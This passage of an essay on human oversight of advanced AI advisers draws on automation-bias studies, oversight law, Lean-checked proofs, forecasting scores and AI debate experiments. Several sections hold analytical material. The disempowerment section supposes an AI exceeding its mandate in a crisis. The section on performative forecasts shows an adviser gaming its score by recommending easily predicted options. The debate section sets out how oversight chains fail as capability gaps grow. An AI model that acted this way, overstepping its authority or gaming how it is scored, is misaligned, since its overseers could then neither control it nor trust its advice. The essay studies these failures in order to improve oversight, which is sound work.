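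He admits that assuming a single AI affects the results. Several systems with different aims might check one another, which would help most with resilience and non-domination. If the minister could replace her adviser with a rival, she would depend less on either. But she might then depend on the AIs as a group, especially if they made the same mistakes, and she still couldn't give the families reasons they could follow.

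### When institutions stop needing people

An AI with limited authority could also gain more over time. Rost expects legislatures to give it new subjects because it handled the old ones well. In a crisis, it might exceed its mandate and get approval afterwards. Elected bodies could authorise every step and still end up with little left to decide.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose their influence even if the law stayed the same. People steer the economy, culture and government partly through deliberate choices, such as how to vote and what to buy. But institutions also serve people because they can't function without people's work. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep workers healthy and educated, and one that depends on soldiers and clerks has to worry that they might refuse to obey. As AI takes over the work,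 these reasons weaken. The losses can reinforce one another, for example if companies that no longer need workers use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. This could happen even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked.

Government by algorithm could erode officials' reluctance to go along with one another. *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (The Regulatory Review, 2025) argues that a liberal state depends on officials who disagree with and resist one another. The framers of the US Constitution, who never had to consider government by algorithm, counted on this resistance to check concentrated power.

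To empty the valley today, the minister needs engineers to certify the danger, drivers for the buses and police officers to remove people from their homes. Some of these workers may have relatives there, and if enough of them refuse, she has to reconsider. If machines did all these jobs, the families could still vote and sue, but the government would lose less by ignoring them. An AI that only advises replaces just the engineers, so this risk comes mostly from AI that also carries out the government's work.

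Critics can reply that many people, such as pensioners, already have influence although no institution needs their work. Politicians court pensioners because they vote. But pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and they vote in elections run by officials who might refuse an order to cancel one. Their example shows that votes can protect a group that doesn't work, but it is weaker evidence that votes would protect everyone if hardly anyone worked.

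Oil revenue lets the Gulf monarchies collect little tax from their citizens, and they give those citizens little say in government. Norway also has oil wealth but has stayed democratic. It was already a democracy when it found oil, which suggests that strong institutions can outlast the incentives that helped create them. But Norway's government still needs Norwegians to staff its ministries and army, while a fully automated government would not.

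The most hopeful reply is that AI could give citizens new power as it takes away the old. Loyal assistants could warn people that they were losing influence and help them organise, much as Andrew Hall hopes. This would make a quiet loss of power less likely. It wouldn't necessarily restore people's leverage, because the government would have assistants too, and families could learn how little the ministry needs them without gaining any way to make it depend on them more.

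Kulveit and colleagues don't establish how strong the pressure they describe will be or how soon it will be felt. Officials also act from conviction and habit, and may go on obeying courts long after they could safely ignore them. Anyone who takes the argument seriously still has a reason to act early. A legislature could, for instance, allow only human officers to remove people from their homes. Such a law would be easiest to pass while the government still employs those officers anyway, because it would be harder to defend once machines could do the job more cheaply.

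## When a human approval is more than a signature

Lawmakers who worry about machines making decisions often require a person to approve the machine's recommendations. The water minister satisfies such a rule, because nobody has to leave the valley until she signs. But her signature may add nothing to the decision, and when an adviser is usually right, signing without studying the question can be rational. Philosophers, psychologists and lawyers have tried to work out when an approval gives a person real control.

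### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons. A soldier who fires whenever a light comes on takes part in every shot but controls very little. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for such control, which they call tracking and tracing.

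Tracking means the system responds to the relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it. If engineers discovered the dam was sounder than anyone had thought, or voters decided to accept more danger for the sake of the villages, the decision about the valley should change accordingly. Tracking doesn't require human approval. An automatic floodgate that opened at the right times would satisfy it, and adding an operator to approve every opening would not improve the tracking.

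Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may fairly hold her responsible for them. She needn't follow every calculation. An airline pilot can know when to trust an autopilot without being able to reproduce its calculations. The water minister knows that her AI adviser forecasts floods well, but neither she nor its developer can say when it would misjudge a resettlement. The order to empty the valley may therefore not be traceable to anyone who understands the system well enough.

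If the minister rubber-stamps the order, she helps meet neither condition. She wouldn't notice if the adviser stopped responding to the right reasons, and she doesn't know enough about the adviser to answer for its recommendations.

### Blame without control

She may have to answer for it anyway. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" (2019). She argues that the nearest human operator of an automated system absorbs the blame and protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but the operators thought it had closed because of a light on the control panel that showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Much of the blame still fell on the operators.

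Holding someone responsible gives her a reason to be careful. But if the minister couldn't have found the adviser's mistake however hard she tried, punishing her won't improve the next decision, and it may spare the developer from having to explain what went wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm that they can't prevent.

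### How often reviewers catch errors

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of seeking and weighing other evidence. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, students monitored gauges in a simulated cockpit. Those with an automated aid missed 41% of the events it failed to report, while students without the aid missed 3%.

Expertise reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms after seeing a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

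Training in using AI doesn't remove it either. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of it. The doctors worked through six cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73% for their diagnoses, while the others scored 85%.

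Reviewers can adopt an AI system's prejudices as well as its mistakes. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between equally qualified job applicants. Without AI, or with AI recommendations that favoured no race, people chose applicants of each race at similar rates. When the recommendations favoured one race, people favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. Some people followed the bias even when they thought the recommendations were poor.

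The effort of disagreeing also matters. Jacob Beck and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check AI suggestions in a labelling task. Those who had to correct any error they flagged were more likely to accept wrong suggestions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 exam answers, about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer, and found this frustrating and ineffective.

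Busy recruiters seem to save time by skipping their review of automated scores. *Meaningful human involvement*, by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, examines how employers use these scores. In one case study, a tool rates job candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every candidate, but she studies the green ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. Most of the employers the ICO looked at believed their tools only supported decisions, but the evidence it saw indicated that the tools were making them.

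In most of these cases, a reviewer could have caught the errors. The doctors had the medical knowledge to diagnose the patients without ChatGPT, and the recruiter could have read the applications. So the evidence shows how people neglect checks they could make. It doesn't measure how they would do with advice that nobody can check, although it gives little reason to expect them to do better.

### Overriding good advice

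Reviewers can also do harm by rejecting sound recommendations. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023) studied American judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. When overriding it, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% outperformed it. Participants in Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf's experiments likewise relied too little on agents they knew were better than them.

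These failures call for opposite remedies, because telling reviewers to be more suspicious helps them catch errors but also makes them reject more good advice. Suppose an adviser answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 950 right. A reviewer who catches half of the 50 errors corrects 25 answers, so she improves on the adviser only if she wrongly overrides fewer than 25 of the 950 right answers, or about 2.6%. She has less room for such mistakes when the adviser is more accurate. If it gets 990 right and she still catches half of its errors, the limit falls to 5 of the 990, or about 0.5%.

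Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, cite a review by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies that fits this pattern. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone, and the losses came in decision tasks. Combining them tended to hurt performance when the AI was better than the people and to help when it was not. Wilson and colleagues infer that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes, but this doesn't follow. If a person is right 70% of the time, an AI system 95% and the two together 90%, the pair does worse than the AI alone but still far better than the person alone. The finding does mean that we can't assume adding a human reviewer to a very good system makes it safer.

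### Whether oversight rules make things worse

Ben Green drew a stronger conclusion in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 such policies and argued that they rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Because the policies seem to deal with the danger, they also "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government" and let agencies avoid responsibility for the harm. An ineffective safeguard could then be worse than none, because without it an agency might never have adopted the algorithm.

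Before agencies deploy an algorithm, Green would require them to justify using one at all and to show evidence that their proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan.

Wilson and colleagues have since called the misleading use of phrases such as "human in the loop" humanwashing, by analogy with greenwashing. They suggest asking what effect the person has on the decision and what evidence there is for it. Gaube and colleagues are more hopeful, and would judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They also want oversight at several levels, so that a radiologist might correct one report while developers watch for falling accuracy over many reports and a compliance officer can order the hospital to retrain the system. People looking at thousands of cases could spot a pattern that no individual reviewer would see, but only where the results become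 known. This would be harder in the minister's case, which concerns a single valley and may not have a result for thirty years.

An agency could answer Green that even a reviewer who catches half the errors is worth having, which is true if the agency would have used the algorithm anyway. His claim that human review legitimizes algorithms is harder to test, because nobody can observe which algorithms agencies would have rejected if they couldn't point to a reviewer. But some laws create the incentive he describes by removing protections once a person takes part in the decision.

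### European and British rules

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard, override or stop the system. Gaube and colleagues describe the article as a way to reduce the risks that technical safeguards can't eliminate, which means relying on people to catch the remaining errors.

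Article 14 doesn't apply yet. A 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, took effect on 27 July and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Under the amended *Article 113*, the rules will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027. These systems include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI that forms part of products such as machinery, the rules will apply from 2 August 2028.

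Under British rules in force since 5 February 2026, set out in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision about a person counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. If such a decision uses personal data and has legal or similarly significant effects, the organisation must tell the person about it and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. If a human was meaningfully involved, the Act requires none of these safeguards. The manager who glanced at the red candidates before rejecting them was not meaningfully involved, in the ICO's view, so those candidates should have had the safeguards.

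The ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), sets out what meaningful involvement requires. The reviewer should assess each decision while she can still change it, and have the authority to do so. She should consider the relevant data and have the training to understand the system's "logic, outputs, limitations, and risks". Spot checks are not enough, because they leave some decisions unreviewed. The consultation on the draft closed in May, but the ICO still described its guidance on the subject as forthcoming in *AdTech 3.0*, a report of 13 November 2026.

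The Act is much less strict about the intelligence services. The equivalent rules don't apply to their decisions if the process includes "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". An officer who approves every recommendation without reading it still has that opportunity.

### What the official found out first

These safeguards cover only solely automated decisions, so someone whose case had a human reviewer needs other law to challenge the decision. In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, Samiul Huq (2026) argues that English courts already have a suitable rule in the duty to inquire, from the 1976 *Tameside* case.

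Tameside's council had agreed to replace its grammar schools with comprehensives, which don't select pupils by ability. After an election, the new council decided to keep the grammar schools, which left little time to select their pupils, and teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The education secretary thought the council was acting unreasonably and ordered it to carry out the old plan. Lord Diplock considered whether the education secretary had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The education secretary knew about the teachers' threat, but he hadn't informed himself adequately because he hadn't established whether the council could select pupils reasonably well without their help.

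Huq would extend this duty to AI. When AI materially influences a decision, officials should look into the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. The more they rely on the system, the more they should find out about it. On this view, the water minister would be legally required to find out whether anyone had tested her adviser on resettlements. That would help her more than an instruction to carefully review advice she can't understand.

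But courts give officials a good deal of discretion. In a case about the reburial of Richard III, the High Court held that it would intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is strict enough for AI. Huq thinks it is, because information about a system becomes essential to a rational decision once officials depend heavily on it. Still, a ministry that had commissioned competent tests would probably satisfy a court, even if those tests did not cover the kind of mistake that mattered.

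### Advice that informs a sentence

American courts have asked how much an official relied on the advice. In *State v. Loomis*, a Wisconsin judge mentioned Eric Loomis's high risk scores from the COMPAS software when sentencing him to six years in prison. The state's supreme court ruled that such scores may inform a sentence but not determine it, and that judges must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence. His judge had given such reasons and said he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores.

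This rule prevents a judge from citing a score and nothing else. But it depends on judges knowing how much a score influenced them, and the hiring experiment suggests that people can follow a recommendation even when they have a low opinion of it. A judge can also usually find independent reasons after seeing the score, because most criminal records contain grounds for both a longer and a shorter sentence.

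### The border towers

The same question is in dispute in the United States. In April 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies to apply extra safeguards to "high-impact" AI, which it defined as AI whose output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. The safeguards include impact assessments, staff training and an opportunity to appeal. In *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (2026), Emily Froude, an analyst at the legal organisation Democracy Forward, criticises the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) for not classing several of its tools as high-impact, even though the budget office presumed that such tools were. DHS's stated reason was that its staff don't fully rely on what the tools produce.

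One of them is a surveillance tower that scans the border, assesses whether an object is likely to be a person, and alerts agents. DHS says the system "merely alerts" agents when something it has learned to detect is present. This argument is reasonable up to a point. If the agents can see the image, they can check whether it shows a person, and they decide whether to stop anyone. A "principal basis" must also mean more than an influence, or almost every tool that officials consult would be high-impact. Froude argues that people can't unsee an AI system's output, so it affects what they do even when they think they are judging independently. She is probably right, but this shows only that the AI influences them.

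Her argument about selection is stronger. Agents can't watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where DHS sends armed officers. Someone reviewing an alert never sees what the tower didn't flag. DHS could reply that an arrest needs its own justification, whatever brought the officers there. But the budget office's definition covers actions as well as decisions, and Froude points out that even an encounter with agents can seriously affect a migrant. The definition also refers to *a* principal basis, so an output can qualify even if agents rely on it only in part.

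DHS's defence depends on how easily its staff can check the output. That defence would be weaker for another tool Froude mentions, an app that maps "potential deportation targets", because an agent can't tell from a map whether the system has picked the right people.

### A reviewer who does everything right

Suppose the water ministry appoints an official to review the resettlement order for each household in the valley. She is well rested, has a month for each case, and won't suffer for refusing an order. She has studied the tests of the adviser, knows about automation bias, and visits every family. She would do well on the British, European and American tests if they all applied to her, but she still can't tell whether a recommendation is sound, because nobody can follow the reasoning behind it.

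| Test | What she can show | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | She knows the adviser's documented limits and can override it | Passes |
| ICO's draft criteria | She reviews every case in time, with training, authority and the relevant data | Passes, depending on what "logic" means |
| *Tameside*, as Huq applies it | The ministry investigated whether the adviser was suitable and reliable | Passes if the tests covered resettlement |
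| *State v. Loomis* | Other facts in the file support moving the family | Usually passes |

Training can teach a reviewer the system's "logic" if that means how it works in general. If it means why the adviser made this particular recommendation, no reviewer could pass, and every decision that relied on the adviser would count as solely automated. A reviewer deciding whether to move a family from a house below an old dam can easily pass the *Loomis* test, because the house's location always gives her some independent reason to move them. She would have had the same reason if the adviser had recommended letting them stay.

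These tests are worth having because a careless reviewer would fail several of them. But they mainly cover the reviewer's powers, effort and preparation, so a reviewer could pass them all and still be unable to tell a good recommendation from a bad one. A philosophical test from Sarah Sterz and colleagues, reported by Faas and colleagues, identifies the problem better. It requires an effective overseer to have the power to intervene, self-control, suitable motives and "epistemic access", which means enough knowledge to recognise a risk and reduce it. The official lacks only epistemic access.

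If an official approves 98% of sound recommendations and 98% of unsound ones, her approval is no evidence that a recommendation is sound. Her record wouldn't reveal this. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes the regulator's earlier advice to look for reviewers who routinely agree with a system and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its output. But anyone reviewing an excellent adviser should agree with it nearly every time, and the official could produce pages of careful notes.

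She may still catch factual errors, such as a wrong address for a family or the adviser not knowing that a grandmother was too ill to move. But her approval is no evidence that the adviser weighed the facts correctly, and the law could treat the decision as automated. The family would then have a right to information, to make representations and to contest the order. They could also ask for human intervention, but the official who took up their case would be no better able to assess the advice than she was.

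## How a weaker judge can check a stronger adviser

An official who could never have worked out a recommendation herself may still be able to check parts of it, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* gives the standard account from computer science. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions it can check quickly. Most researchers believe that some problems in NP are not in P, although nobody has proved it.

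Checking a solution is also easier for people than finding one. In 2019 the mathematician Hao Huang published a short proof of the sensitivity conjecture, which had been open for nearly thirty years. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Sensitivity Conjecture resolved*, estimated that the proof was hundreds of thousands or millions of times harder to find than to fully understand.

How much this helps the water minister depends on what her adviser tells her, because different kinds of claims need different checks. A clerk can redo the calculation that 20 buses can move 2,000 people in a day. The chance of a great flood is a prediction, which later events may or may not support. The claim that resettlement is better than raising the dam rests on a long argument, and the claim that safety matters more than keeping the villages together is a value judgment.

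### Proofs

The capability gap matters least when the advice is a mathematical proof. Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a programming language whose software checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. The check is mechanical, so it works the same way on a superhuman system's proof as on a student's.

In October 2026 OpenAI announced a Lean-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. It gave the proof to a committee of five outside experts, who held it back from publication while they checked it. *Нейросеть OpenAI поставила физиков в тупик* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in November nobody could fully understand the proof. The committee accepted the result anyway. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues,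 2026) explains that a computer can check whether the formal proof is valid. The hard part was determining whether it proved the theorem OpenAI had announced.

To answer that, Douglas and colleagues compared the definitions in the Lean code with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction, which no proof checker would have detected.

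Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) shows how easily people can misstate a theorem in Lean. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. A natural way of writing this in Lean also allows zero, which makes the statement false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of that version. But if a faulty statement happened to be true, Lean would accept a correct proof of it, and a careless reader would think the original theorem had been proved. In about 38 of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did.

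Experts still have much less to read than they would without Lean. In the computer-checked classification of finite simple groups, the file containing the theorem draws on more than 250,000 lines of code, but experts only have to read about 5,600 of them, which contain the definitions, to understand the theorem's statement.

### Knowing that something is true and knowing why

Another proof from November 2026 shows what a Lean certificate leaves out. The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture implies that quantum computers usually can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer reads of the data than ordinary computers need. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), from the startup Physical Superintelligence, presents a proof that was found with a research system running an unreleased Anthropic model and formalised in Lean.

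In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) says that he hasn't yet understood the proof of his own conjecture. He believes it because it has a Lean certificate and because other experts have gone through it and understood it. He has reason to value the certificate. As he records in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, he announced a human proof in 2019, but its discoverers later retracted it when another mathematician found an apparently fatal flaw in one lemma.

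The certificate shows him that the conjecture is true, but not why. To learn why, he can read *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* by Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026). These four computer scientists worked to understand the AI's proof, organised it around four main steps and related each step to earlier research. They accepted a weaker numerical bound to make the ideas clearer. A mathematician who follows their account may be able to use the proof's ideas, and not only its result, on another problem.

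A certificate can't settle the minister's question, because nobody can write "resettlement is best for the valley" as a theorem. That would require an exact definition of "best", which the voters disagree about, and axioms describing the river and the families, which have to come from evidence. If the flood record is wrong, a valid proof based on it could still give her the wrong answer.

Software can check some of the advice exactly, such as whether a plan stays within its budget or requires a bus to be in two places at once. The minister should ask for as much of the case as possible in a form that software can check. She would then have to make sure, as the Yang–Mills committee did, that the adviser had answered the question she asked.

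### Scoring predictions

A track record lets people judge a forecaster without following its reasoning. The simplest measure is the percentage of predictions that came true, but that percentage depends on how hard the questions were. Anyone can get a perfect record by predicting that the sun will rise. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) concludes that we can only compare forecasters with one another.

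Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares forecasters with a logarithmic score. On a yes-or-no question, one forecaster's lead over another is 100 times the natural logarithm of *p*/*q*, where *p* and *q* are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened. Suppose the adviser gives a 90% chance that the river will pass a certain mark this month, and an engineer gives 60%. If the river passes it, the adviser leads the engineer by 100 × ln(0.9/0.6), or about 41 points. If it doesn't, the adviser trails by 100 × ln(0.4/0.1), or about 139 points. This rule penalizes overconfidence heavily, and forecasters get the best average score by stating the probability they believe.

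In summer 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots by 0.26 points per question, according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). On a yes-or-no question, that lead means giving about 0.3% more probability to what happened. If the teams were equally good, luck would still produce a gap at least that big about 94% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points, or 22% more probability given to what happened. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in 2026.

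Bots have done even better in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. De Neufville, who was working with a company that enters such contests, reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that bots held five of the top ten places in August 2026. They held the top two when the contest ended in September, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026).

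AI forecasters are roughly as good as the best human forecasters. The minister's adviser would be far better than both, but the same scoring would work for it.

### From this month to the next thirty years

These contests use questions that can be answered within months, but the minister's decision concerns the coming decades. Philip Tetlock, who ran the best-known studies of expert forecasting, wrote with Dan Gardner in *Superforecasting* (2015) that experts' predictions grew less accurate the further ahead they looked, approaching chance at five years. An AI system might predict accurately further ahead, but a good record on this month's river levels would not show that it could.

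Rare events make the record even less useful. Suppose the adviser gives a 4% chance of a great flood in the valley over thirty years, and a rival system gives 8%. There will probably be no flood, and that outcome would favour the adviser's estimate by odds of only 96 to 92. After thirty years, the ministry would have learned almost nothing about which system was right. It could learn more by scoring both systems on hundreds of valleys at once, provided the floods were largely independent.

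Alexander asked two AI forecasting services whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. They gave chances of 7% and 8.8%, and a human expert gave 5% to 10%. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but all three forecasts may rest on the same research, and nobody can score them until 2040.

The ministry could instead ask for short-term predictions that bear on the long-term outcome. If the adviser predicts that resettled families will prosper, it should also be able to predict how many adults will have jobs after a year and how many children will have changed schools twice. If those predictions turn out badly wrong, the ministry would have reason to doubt the rest of the advice. The ministry could also test the adviser on villages that other governments moved in the 1980s. But the adviser's training data may include what happened to those villages, in which case it would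 be recalling the outcomes rather than predicting them.

### When advice changes what happens

Advice to a government, unlike a weather forecast, can affect what it predicts. Researchers call such predictions performative. If the adviser warns that a flood will kill 200 people and the families leave, nobody dies, and a crude record would show the warning as a mistake. A prediction that the valley will empty can also make itself true if it leads the ministry to stop repairing the road.

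One solution is to ask the adviser for a separate forecast for each option and score only the forecast for the option the minister chooses. But this could reward bad advice. Suppose raising the dam would probably be better for the families than resettling them, but its results are hard to predict, while those of resettlement are almost certain. An adviser trained to get the best score would do well to recommend resettlement, because if the minister chose it, the adviser would be scored on the easier forecast.

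Yiling Chen and colleagues showed in *Decision Markets with Good Incentives* (2011) that a decision-maker can remove this temptation by giving every option some chance of being chosen and weighting the score more heavily when an unlikely option is chosen. The ministry could do this with grants for flood-proofing houses by deciding at random for a few similar households, but it could hardly decide at random whether to move everyone out of a valley.

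### Having an opponent point out the mistake

Events may never settle an argument about policy, but the minister can sometimes judge it if someone shows her where it goes wrong. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a test of 50 problems that physicists had solved but not published. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seemed to get nearly 90% of them right. When the examiners showed it the human solutions and asked where it had gone wrong, it identified subtle errors in those solutions instead, and it turned out to have answered 49 correctly. The physicists had missed these errors in their own work but could recognise them once the model had pointed them out.

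Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed using this on purpose in *AI safety via debate* (2018). In the minister's case, a debate would go like this:

1. She asks whether to resettle the valley or raise the dam.
2. Two equally capable AI systems each defend one answer, and each gets a reward only if she chooses its answer.
3. The first gives its main reasons. The second attacks the weakest one, for instance by saying that the estimated cost of the dam depends on bad data.
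4. The first defends that estimate with more detailed claims, and the second attacks one of those.
5. They continue until they disagree about something she can check, such as whether a survey found solid rock under the dam.
6. She settles that point and chooses the side it supports.

The judge never has to follow the whole argument. If it had 1,024 steps and each challenge halved the part in dispute, ten challenges would leave her a single step to check. The hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because a dishonest debater has to defend every false step while an honest one needs to expose only one. Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect debaters, a judge who can check only short proofs could correctly answer a much larger class of questions than NP, including who would win a complicated board game, which may have no short proof.

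But an honest debater may know that a conclusion is false without being able to find the mistake. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this problem in 2020, after trials in which people played the debaters. Suppose a long argument contains one bad step and neither side can tell where. The honest debater can only say that the argument probably contains an error, which sounds like an excuse. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed that one system should break its case into smaller claims and the other should estimate how likely each is to be true. They proved that an honest debater can then win without needing much more computing power than its opponent. The proof assumes that tiny changes in those estimates don't overturn the conclusion.

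### What happens in debate experiments

The earliest results were mixed. In 2018 Irving and colleagues used a simple image classifier as the judge and showed it only six pixels of each handwritten digit. The classifier identified 59.4% of the digits when the pixels were random and 88.9% when two debaters chose them. But in 2022 Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer hard questions about stories they had little time to read.

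Longer debates worked better. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about stories that the judges could not read. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, but 74% after hearing from a single adviser who defended the wrong answer half the time. When the people arguing were more skilled, judges were more accurate after debates and less accurate after hearing from a single adviser. This matters because AI systems can already be more persuasive than expert debaters, and a debate at least gives that skill to both sides.

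Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models in 2024. Human judges were right 88% of the time with a debate and 60% without help. Weaker language models acting as judges were right 76% of the time with a debate and 48% without help.

In all of these experiments, the debaters could see something the judge could not. The minister can see all the evidence but can't reason about it well enough. Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested something closer to her situation in 2024, using weak language models to judge stronger ones. When only the debaters could read a text, the judge did better with debate than alone. When the judge had the same information as the debaters and was simply less capable, the results were mixed. This is the least encouraging result for the minister, although the judge still did better with debate than with a single adviser who might be arguing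 for the wrong answer.

In a 2025 study of judges who already had strong opinions, Salman Rahman and colleagues asked people to assess disputed claims about COVID-19. Hearing two AI systems debate made them about 10% more accurate overall than hearing one. The gain was 15.2% for people with mainstream beliefs but only 4.7% for sceptics. So debate can help people judge topical factual questions, but it helps less when they start out mistaken. A voter who has already made up her mind about the dam might be hard to help.

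*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Joshua Engels and colleagues, 2025) estimates how a capability gap affects oversight. It measures the gap on the Elo scale used for chess ratings. A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about 91% of their games, counting each draw as half a win. The paper considers chains of overseers in which each AI system checks a slightly stronger one. It estimates that when the strongest system is 400 points above the first overseer, even a chain with the best number of links would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate and only 10% of the time in a game about finding flaws planted in computer code. The estimated success rates fall further as the gap grows.

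These estimates come from games between language models, and the exact figures probably won't apply to a water ministry. But they suggest that debate works better than some other checks when the adviser is more capable than the judge, though it can't make up for every difference in ability. Debate would help the minister most in disputes she can settle by looking something up.

### Judgments of value

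Debate can't settle how much a village is worth, because the answer depends partly on the judge's own values. It can show her a consideration she missed, and she may change her mind, but she can't use a survey or river gauge to check whether her new judgment is better.

She can check whether the adviser is consistent. Her staff could describe the valley again, but with villagers who are richer or follow a different religion, and see whether the adviser still recommends moving them. If an irrelevant detail changes its answer, its judgment is unreliable. They could also check whether it has applied the priorities the voters chose. These tests would catch a careless or biased adviser, but one that consistently gave too little weight to people's attachment to their homes would pass the consistency test. She would have to notice that fault by comparing its recommendations with what she and the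 voters believe.

### Why a second AI adviser may add little

The minister could also ask another AI system. But as with Goldman's gurus and their followers, agreement means little between advisers who make the same mistakes. Most pairs of AI systems are only partly independent.

Suppose two advisers answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions and each gets 50 wrong. How useful the second adviser is as a check on the first depends on how many of those errors they share.

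| Errors both make | Questions on which they disagree | First adviser's errors that this reveals | Chance they are right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 (independent) | 95 | 47.5 | 99.7% |
| 25 | 50 | 25 | 97.4% |
| 40 | 20 | 10 | 95.9% |
| 50 (copies) | 0 | 0 | 95% |

If they share 40 errors, the second adviser's agreement raises the minister's confidence by less than one point, and their disagreements alert her to only a fifth of the first adviser's mistakes. When they disagree, she still can't tell which is right. Adding more advisers with the same 40 errors would never expose those errors.

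A much weaker source can be more informative than a stronger one if its errors are independent of the adviser's. If the minister forms her own opinion before she hears the advice, her agreement confirms it better than agreement from a second system that shares 40 errors with the first.

Real systems share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues examined more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Shashwat Goel and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models used as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. So as systems improve, a second system's opinion may become less independent while people become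 less able to check the advice themselves.

Consulting more advisers doesn't help by itself either. In the summer forecasting contest, the ten best bots were 0.26 points behind the professionals, but a team of all 274 was 12.08 points behind.

The ministry could choose advisers from different developers, give them separate flood records and measure how often they make the same mistakes. It could also ask a second system to look for flaws in the recommendation instead of making its own. Even a copy of the adviser might find some, just as people can find mistakes in their own essays, but it would still miss any flaw the adviser is unable to detect.

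### Assessors inside AI companies

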